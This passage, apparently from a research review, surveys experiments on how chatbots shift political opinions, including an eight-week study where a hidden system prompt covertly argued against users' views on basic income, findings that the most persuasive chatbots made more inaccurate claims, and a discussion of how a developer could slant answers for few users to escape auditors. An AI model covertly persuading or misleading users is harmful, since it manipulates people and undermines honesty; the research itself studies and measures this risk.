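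In November 2025, the same researchers asked 6,157 people about these fees or the minimum wage, and had a chatbot argue against each person's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved support by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Developers have since released newer models, so this ranking may no longer hold. All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal side than the conservative one, but the liberal arguments went to conservatives and the conservative arguments to liberals, so the difference may come from the audiences rather than the models.

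Chatbots were also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots and humans arguing for the same British policies by text. The chatbots moved agreement by about 13 points, against 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

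The chatbots' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People can speak much faster than they type, so these results may not apply to face-to-face persuasion such as door-to-door canvassing.

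This study also has the longest follow-up, at five to ten months after the conversations. By then, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A developer that wanted to influence a referendum would therefore do best to reach voters shortly before the vote or repeat its arguments.

### Model size, training and personalisation

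Developers can make a chatbot more persuasive by training a larger model, changing its post-training or giving it different instructions. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each of these affected persuasiveness and accuracy.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | +1.6 points | Higher, among models with the same post-training |
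| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 points | Share of accurate claims 12.5 points lower |
| Extra training of open models for persuasion | +2.3 points | Share of accurate claims 2.2 points lower |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points | Lower in the most persuasive models, for example 62% accurate instead of 78% in the newer GPT-4o |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference between them shows how much a developer can change through post-training alone. Across the experiments, training models for persuasion increased their persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and instructing them to use facts increased it by 27%, from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

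Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had warned of a "manipulation machine" that would target each person's vulnerabilities. In the British experiments, some models received the participant's explanation of her views, and others were trained on such explanations along with details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found no significant benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages. But none of these models had access to years of private conversations, which might allow much better tailoring.

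These results imply that developers have an advantage in building persuasive chatbots, but not a monopoly. A developer controls the post-training of its own models and could keep an especially persuasive version for itself. However, extra training raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The best commercial model in the study reached 11.8. A campaign or propagandist with little money could therefore have a chatbot almost as persuasive as the leading ones, without the safeguards that a large developer might impose.

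Customers can also use the leading models to persuade. In Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment, a chatbot refused to argue its assigned side in only one conversation. Developers could change that by deciding which positions their models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders. Developers' most important advantage is probably their audience, since millions of people already bring their questions to ChatGPT, while a campaign with a small model has to get voters to talk to it.

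### Facts, true and false

In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive chatbots were generally those that made the most factual claims, meaning statements that can be checked. On average, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the chatbot.

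The most persuasive chatbots also made more inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Chatbots with this combination made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of under six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

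The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of well-supported ones. The falsehoods didn't put people off either. In the study of expert persuaders, participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

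Experiments that stop chatbots from using facts give stronger evidence that facts help them persuade. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. This reduced the gap between people who talked with chatbots arguing for opposing sides from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

It is less clear whether telling a chatbot to use *more* facts makes it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction as the British experiments and found no benefit overall. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also suggest that banning facts may weaken a model's arguments in other ways, which would make facts look more important than they are. The results are compatible if chatbots need some facts to be convincing but some models already use enough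 without being told.

### Actions and moral judgements

A developer that wants to influence an election needs people to vote, not just change their survey answers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

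The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Telling the chatbot to use facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action, but they could compare only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

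Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. In Lin and colleagues' American election experiment, each chatbot likewise made its own candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote. A developer could therefore help one side by encouraging only its supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind. Signing a petition takes less effort than voting, though, so the effect on turnout could be much smaller.

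There is weaker evidence that chatbots can change moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts that a participant had rated above the middle of the scale, and for a stricter view of those rated below it. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 for the first group of acts and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for the second. They still differed from the original ratings two weeks later, when 47 people returned.

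This design makes it hard to rule out chance. A participant who happens to give an unusually high or low rating will probably give one closer to the middle next time, which is also where the chatbot was pushing. The control scenarios would not reveal this drift because their average rating was near the middle from the start. The researchers report that further checks ruled it out. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

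### Correcting false beliefs

A persuasive conversation can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4, which addressed their specific reasons for believing it. Their belief fell sharply, although psychologists had often assumed that evidence could do little to change such beliefs.

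In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) examined why the method works. In the first of two new experiments, average belief among people who had the standard conversation fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject. Of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 23% thought it more likely false afterwards, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

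The researchers also changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Halving the length of the chatbot's replies, presenting the exchange as a debate or telling the chatbot to inform rather than persuade made no detectable difference. A single tailored message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. The effect clearly weakened, to 3.8 points, only when the researchers removed facts and reasoned argument. People with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more, but even those with fairly low trust changed theirs by about 11 points.

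*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applied the method to theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Republicans believed these theories more strongly at the start, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the conversations changed beliefs.

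Whether this power does good depends on who chooses which beliefs to target and whether the chatbot's evidence is true. The study of expert persuaders cites research in which AI persuaded people to *adopt* conspiracy theories. A developer that can talk millions of people out of a false belief could use much the same method to spread one, and the accuracy results suggest many of them wouldn't notice.

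### Objections to the experiments

The conspiracy experiments suggest that little of the effect comes from participants saying what they think the researchers want to hear. The chatbot that avoided facts still told people their theory was false, so they could guess the desired answer just as easily, but their belief fell by only 3.8 points, about a third as much as with the standard chatbot. Politeness alone also doesn't explain why people would sign a real petition. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as an attempt to please, but this argument applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted.

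Another objection is that people in an experiment may know that the chatbot is trying to persuade them, whereas a developer would hide it. Nature Asia (2025), in a summary for journalists, said that Lin and colleagues' participants knew this, but according to the study's supplement, the American participants were told the AI was neutral and learned only afterwards that it had been instructed to persuade them. In the conspiracy experiments, people who knew in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds moved by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for those who used the standard version. That difference could be chance, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so disclosure might still weaken persuasion moderately, as the warnings about political bias did in the experiment on misconceptions.

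Payment is a more serious problem, because it guarantees that people hear the argument. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, and on average they continued for seven, so many of them were evidently interested. But outside an experiment, a voter can ask one question about rent control, skim the answer and leave. When Velez and colleagues hid political arguments in people's everyday chatbot use for eight weeks, the effect on their views was small.

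## How much do chatbots change opinions in everyday use?

In the most realistic experiment so far, people used a chatbot for whatever they liked while it covertly argued against one of their political views. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved about a tenth as far as those of people who had one openly persuasive conversation. Chatbots can also shift opinions without being told to persuade, through what they emphasise in ordinary answers.

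### A hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues tested what would happen if a developer secretly told its chatbot to argue about a policy. In the summer of 2026, they emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a chatbot built for the study. It ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. Participants could carry over their preferences from other chatbots. For the first four weeks, they did paid tasks such as planning trips, to get used to the chatbot before the persuasion began. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

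The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used it without the instruction, but during the final survey they talked to a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead.

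The hidden instruction told the chatbot to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. The chatbot could then explain what a basic income is and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. An opponent of basic income who asked how to budget after losing her job might read, in passing, that regular payments would help people in her position.

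The researchers chose basic income because it was a subject on which persuasion had a good chance of working. Politicians rarely discuss it, so many people probably have no settled opinion on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about money. On this platform, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

Even so, the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks. Overall, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or roughly two per person.

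| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion of basic income, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
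| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment found no reliable effect and no sign of one developing over time.

### Why the effect was so small

The models were capable of changing opinions. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

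Velez and colleagues emphasise that the persuasion rarely reached people. The hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side. The rest either never gave the chatbot a chance to argue that side or received only a hedged mention of it. If the instruction affected only the people who received a clear argument, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14).

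That is about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Rarity therefore halved the effect, but the weakness of the message reduced it much more. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in stealth conversations, compared with 212 in overt ones. Stealth users had also usually come to talk about something else.

Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because participants gave their opinions straight after it. About a quarter of people had raised a suitable subject within 24 hours of the final survey, and among them the stealth effect was 0.10 standard deviations, three times the average. The effect may therefore fade within days. But the researchers did not randomise who raised such subjects or when, so these people may differ from the others in ways that affected the result.

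Comparing people who had many conversations about basic income with people who had none would also be misleading, because someone who often asks about money worries may be changing her mind about basic income anyway. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain more generally that researchers can randomly assign an instruction, but each user helps create the conversation that follows. In their example, a therapist calms a chatbot told to be rude, while an internet troll provokes it.

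Velez and colleagues got round this by using conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. In the stealth group, the top third for predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. Since even the top third averaged fewer than two, this doesn't show what twenty or fifty would do.

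An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hidden persuasion works better when the user is already discussing the subject. In July, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. They secretly instructed it to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and to give others a balanced account. Those who got the one-sided version became 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media, about five times the stealth effect on basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks.

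This test is closer than the main experiment to the case of a resident who asks a chatbot about rent control and gets an answer that the developer has quietly slanted. Because she raises the topic herself, the chatbot doesn't need to find a way to bring it up.

### What users noticed

The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, so a developer might not see the dissatisfaction in its usage figures for some time.

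Ordinary users might notice less, because the consent form had warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. But a developer that pushed harder would probably annoy people more. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention basic income, generated new replies under the overt instruction, and scored both versions with a reward model as a stand-in for users' preferences. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of cases.

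### How far the result applies

Some features of the experiment probably exaggerate what a developer could achieve. Participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and the home page steered them towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, where more people have made up their minds.

Other features of the study may lead it to understate the effect. The instruction was deliberately restrained and covered a single issue. It was also given only through the system prompt, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks when the persuasion began, but some people have used ChatGPT for years.

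Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited signed up, and those in the experiment were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so the experiment can't show how long the effect on opinions of basic income lasted.

### Influence that nobody intended

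*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied models that had not been told to persuade. It asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. Afterwards, 44% of those who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers on American political issues moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure counts moves in both directions, and some people change their answers whenever they repeat a survey, so average opinion moved less.

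The researchers compared the chatbots' influence with that of deliberative polls to judge whether it was good or bad. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts, and organisers survey them before and after. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with chatbots. This suggests that people were partly responding to information and arguments they would accept after careful thought, though the two processes could produce similar results for different reasons. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chatbots did not narrow it.

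The six models had similar effects. If that is generally true, opinions will shift in much the same way whichever chatbot people use, and competition between developers will not offset the shift. But only about 40 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Pradhan and colleagues found that more recent models differ considerably in how hard they push a view.

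An answer can also shift opinion through emphasis alone. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and 1968 student protests over ethnic representation. The summaries came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. The researchers then asked for opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

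People who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave answers 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than people who read Wikipedia's. When the researchers gave the model a liberal outlook, the difference doubled to 0.28. A conservative outlook moved answers 0.13 standard deviations in the conservative direction, mostly among readers who were already conservative.

The default effect is four times as large as the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, probably because everybody read the whole text and answered immediately. It was also measured on only two events and with one old model. Wikipedia is not perfectly neutral, so the experiment shows that the two sources lead readers to different opinions but not which account is fairer.

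Emphasis can also push some people away from the view it favours. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built three chatbots that gave the same facts about American defence spending. One was neutral, and the other two appealed to particular values, one to suggest a lower budget and the other a higher one. On average, people moved towards the side their chatbot favoured. But about a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts became more committed to their original position, as did more than half of liberals who talked to the one that favoured increases. The analysis covers only 336 of the 514 people recruited, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently. If the pattern holds, a slant that appeals to one group's values could have little net effect on a divided public.

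### Assistants that suggest what to write

People also use AI to write about public issues, and its suggestions can influence their own opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were twice as likely as unaided writers to agree with the assistant in their posts, Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had also shifted towards the assistant's side.

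*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with a total of 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, while an AI assistant offered to complete their sentences with arguments for one side. Those who saw the suggestions moved almost half a point towards that side on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards that side.

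That is about as large as the effect of the overt conversation about basic income, although the questions were different. Yet roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. The suggestions changed opinions more inside the essay than as a separate text. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

These effects are so much larger than that of stealth persuasion partly because the essay format required everyone to write about the chosen issue, so the assistant did not depend on the subject coming up. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the assistant's selection of ideas also matters. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from those the assistant offered. A tenant who lets an assistant suggest arguments about rent control may reject every claim she thinks is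 false and still write a one-sided letter, because she never thought of the missing arguments. The study did not test cause and effect, and its assistant, like those in the other experiments, was deliberately slanted.

A writing assistant can also influence people other than its user. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political proposals, and ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek wrote paragraphs based on their answers. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. If many people post such paragraphs unchanged, any slant in the model's wording will also reach readers who have never used a chatbot. However, people may edit more carefully when writing to a newspaper than when taking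 part in a study.

### Compared with campaigns

Velez and colleagues compare the stealth effect with the effect of campaign adverts on how favourably people view candidates. They cite a 2020 paper by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, which drew on 59 experiments and found small effects regardless of message, sender or audience. They also cite Kalla and Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaigns' contact with voters in general elections had minimal persuasive effects.

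The chatbot with the hidden instruction changed opinions in eight weeks about as much as general election adverts do, but it had an easier subject. Few people had thought about the policy in the instruction, whereas election adverts and canvassers try to change opinions about candidates whom voters already know. Adverts can do much better on a less familiar policy. One on college fees that Chen, Kalla and Le tested raised support by 13.5 percentage points, though participants had no choice about receiving it.

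A hidden instruction is far cheaper than an advertising campaign, however, because the developer already has the audience.

### A rough calculation for the United States

A chatbot's effect on national opinion depends on how many people it reaches. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Far fewer, 8% of adults, use any chatbot for election information, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that the survey covered 5,273 people in mid-October, and that candidates' positions and fact-checking were among the most common reasons given for using chatbots this way. In a May poll of registered voters, 15% planned to get political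 information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

Suppose that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a hidden instruction to promote one policy, and that its effect on every user was the same as in the experiment. Alternatively, suppose that everyone who seeks election information from a chatbot had one overt conversation, and that all the chatbots argued for the same side. Multiplying the share of people reached by the effect on each gives the shift in the whole population, assuming that nobody else's opinion changes:

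| Scenario | Share reached | Effect on those reached | Shift in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion of all ChatGPT users | 44% | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 0.44 points (−0.7 to 1.6) |
| One overt conversation, October share | 8% | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) | 1.7 points (1.4 to 2.0) |
| One overt conversation, May share of registered voters | 15% | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) | 3.2 points (2.5 to 3.7) |

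Even the smallest of these shifts, if real, could decide a close election. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the writing experiments, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But the ranges in the table reflect only sampling error in the measured effects, and the assumptions add much more uncertainty.

The figures in every row may be too high, because the chatbots in the experiment argued against whatever each participant believed, while a developer that wanted to introduce a basic income would push everyone towards it. About 60% of the participants already supported the idea, so they could not become new supporters. If only the other 40% could be won over, the stealth figure would fall from 0.44 to about 0.2 points, and the 1.7-point figure to about 0.7.

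The stealth figure also assumes that ordinary users have as many suitable conversations as people who were paid for ten a week. On the other hand, a developer could use a less restrained instruction than the experiment did, at a greater risk of discovery. The range includes zero, so the data are compatible with no shift, but they are also compatible with a shift of more than a point.

The overt scenario is less plausible. Most people who ask about an election want facts, and many would stop reading if the chatbot started to argue with them. Several companies would have to promote the same side, and journalists would soon hear about it. The 21-point effect was also for an unfamiliar policy. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot raised its candidate's share by only 1.4 to 2.1 points. An effect of that size on 8% of adults would shift the overall share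 by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

A careful developer would more likely slant its answers quietly, and only for people who raised the subject themselves, as in the social media test. If that test's effect of 0.17 standard deviations converted to percentage points at the same rate as the overt effect on basic income, it would be about 10 points. If this happened to 8% of adults, the average shift across all adults would be 0.8 points. This conversion is very rough, and again the participants were paid to talk to the chatbot.

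The 8% may be too low for some purposes. It probably leaves out people who ask about rents or taxes without thinking of it as election research. Caucus AI also expected far more voters to come across AI-written election information through Google than through chatbots. And opinion in one local contest, such as a race for county judge, can shift much more than the national average.

### What the experiments have not tested

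Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using a chatbot. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, senior author of the study on historical summaries, says the modest effects it found "could compound" with frequent use. The weekly surveys on basic income did not show effects building up in this way, but most participants saw only a few mentions.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and each time then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the two differed, and their judgements became more biased through the interaction. It is unknown whether political opinions shift in the same way, since people have more reason to defend them than a guess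 about faces.

A developer could also slant its chatbot's answers slightly on hundreds of issues instead of arguing about one. Someone whose views moved a little on taxes, housing and policing might eventually switch parties, even if each change was too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Velez and colleagues point out that such a slant would appear in many more answers, giving outside auditors more chances to find it.

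Omissions are harder for users to detect than added text. Some participants in the stealth experiment noticed the sentences that the chatbot added. If it had instead left out every study that favoured basic income, they would have seen nothing odd. Researchers could test this by randomly removing one side's evidence from answers to questions that people ask anyway, then comparing users' opinions and suspicions.

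These experiments also measured what people thought about an issue, but not how important they thought it was. A resident whose chatbot mentions high rents whenever she asks about her budget may come to see housing as the city's biggest problem. She could then choose a different candidate for mayor without changing her mind about rent control.

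## Do chatbots concentrate influence more than earlier media did?

ChatGPT accounts for about four-fifths of chatbot use, so a single company can change what more than a billion people read. Even so, the best evidence that one outlet can move real votes still comes from television. The argument that chatbots will concentrate influence further has five steps:

1. A few developers answer questions for more than a billion people.
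2. A developer can change every conversation at once.
3. The conversations are private, so rivals and critics can't reply to what they don't see.
4. A chatbot gives one answer, while a search engine lists many pages.
5. People also ask chatbots which other sources to believe, so a developer can weaken the sources that might contradict it.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access to the best chatbots would not solve the problem. If both sides in a referendum used them to campaign, neither would gain an advantage, but both would depend on the companies that build them.

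### One company and a billion users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. In June 2026, the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time, to 46.4%, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). If 1.1 billion users are 46.4% of the total, the total is about 2.4 billion, which probably counts many people twice because they use more than one chatbot.

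ChatGPT's lead is much larger in sessions than in users. It had about 61 billion sessions in September, more than 81% of the total for six chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). No rival reached 10%. Based on June user numbers, that is about 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user, compared with fewer than 12 for each Gemini user. OpenAI also said earlier in 2026 that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the time spent on AI apps. By Prat's method, time matters more than the number of users, so the first step of the argument is sound.

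But Google was already similarly dominant in 2020, when it handled nearly 90% of American web searches, according to the judge who ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. Chatbots also take up little of the time people spend on news. The earlier calculation with Prat's formula gave all chatbots together an attention share of 1.9%. If ChatGPT has 81% of that, its share is 1.5%. If one voter in ten is naive, OpenAI could swing at most 0.15% of the vote through news alone.

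### One change, one answer

A television network also reaches its whole audience at once. But a slanted programme needs presenters, editors and producers, any of whom could object. A chatbot developer needs fewer people to change an instruction, though the change mostly affects users who raise the subject. Central control also makes corrections quick, as when xAI removed Grok's instruction about South Africa within hours.

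Rivals and critics can watch a broadcast and respond to it. They can't see other people's conversations with a chatbot, but they can ask it the same questions. If a developer slants an answer for everyone, a single test account will receive it. If the developer slants the answer for only one user in a thousand, 50 randomly chosen accounts have about a 5% chance of including at least one of those users (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Privacy therefore hides targeted slants much better than general ones. Campaigns have long been able to target people privately by letter and phone, but they have to pay for each letter or call.

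According to *AI as Part of Self* (2026), search engines encouraged people to compare sources, while a chatbot merges them into one authoritative reply. But lists of links can be slanted too. Damião and colleagues collected about 4,360 first pages of results from four search engines before the 2024 elections. In Europe, results from Yahoo and DuckDuckGo mentioned the radical right more often than all other political families combined. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% if the economy is excluded. The other three search engines were more balanced. Readers who distrust the first result can scroll down to another, though most clicks go to the top three.

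People also use chatbots to judge other sources. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI could protect people from manipulation in this way. But a developer could also have its chatbot cast doubt on a newspaper that had exposed the chatbot's slant. In a 2024 experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, people who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks became less likely to believe true headlines that it had wrongly called false. The experiment only covered single headlines, so it doesn't show that a chatbot could turn people against a newspaper they have read for years.

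### What earlier media did to votes and opinions

Fox News, a conservative American television channel, started in 1996, and cable companies added it town by town. In a 2007 paper, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used this gradual spread to estimate the channel's effect on voting in about 9,000 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained Fox News than in similar towns that had not. Only about 35% of households could get the channel, so the national effect was about 0.15 to 0.2 points. Even an effect this small could matter in an election as close as the one in 2000, when George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

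This study measured real votes across whole towns, which no chatbot experiment has done. But cable companies didn't choose towns at random, so the result depends on how well the economists adjusted for differences between the towns.

In a 2017 paper, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used cable channel numbers to estimate how Fox News affected voting. People watch a channel more if it has a low number on their cable system, for reasons unrelated to politics. Among people who watched Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week because of its number, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points. They also estimated that without Fox News, the Republican share would have been about six points lower in 2008. That estimate is much less certain because it relies on a model of how viewers choose channels and change their views over several years.

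Search rankings have had larger effects, but only in experiments. For a 2015 paper, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson recruited 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched an election on a mock search engine that ranked real web pages in favour of one candidate. The number who preferred that candidate rose by 20% or more. Damião and colleagues cite this as a shift among up to 20% of undecided voters, but the original figure is a relative increase. If 50 out of 100 people preferred the candidate beforehand, a 20% increase would bring the number to 60, a shift of 10 percentage points. The experiments show that the order of results can strongly influence people who have just read them, but not that the effect lasts or that any real search engine favours a candidate.

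Researchers tested social media under much more realistic conditions. In the autumn of 2020, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting American users for three months around the presidential election. In one experiment, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users saw either the usual ranked feed or a chronological one. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably differ. In another experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, reducing content from like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

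These experiments are more convincing than most research on earlier media because they randomly assigned feeds to people using the real platforms. However, none of the feeds was designed to favour a candidate, so the results don't show that a company would fail if it tried to help one. Participants' friends mostly kept their usual feeds, so the experiments also couldn't detect changes that spread through society. Critics pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary feed around the election to reduce untrustworthy news, which may have affected the comparison.

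Chatbots fit the same pattern. People paid to read a one-sided source in a study may change their minds a good deal, whether the source is a chatbot or a list of links. In everyday use, the effects are around a percentage point or too small to detect. But the longest experiment with a covertly slanted chatbot lasted eight weeks, whereas Fox News viewers chose to watch a consistently slanted channel for years.

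### Do rival chatbots give the same answers?

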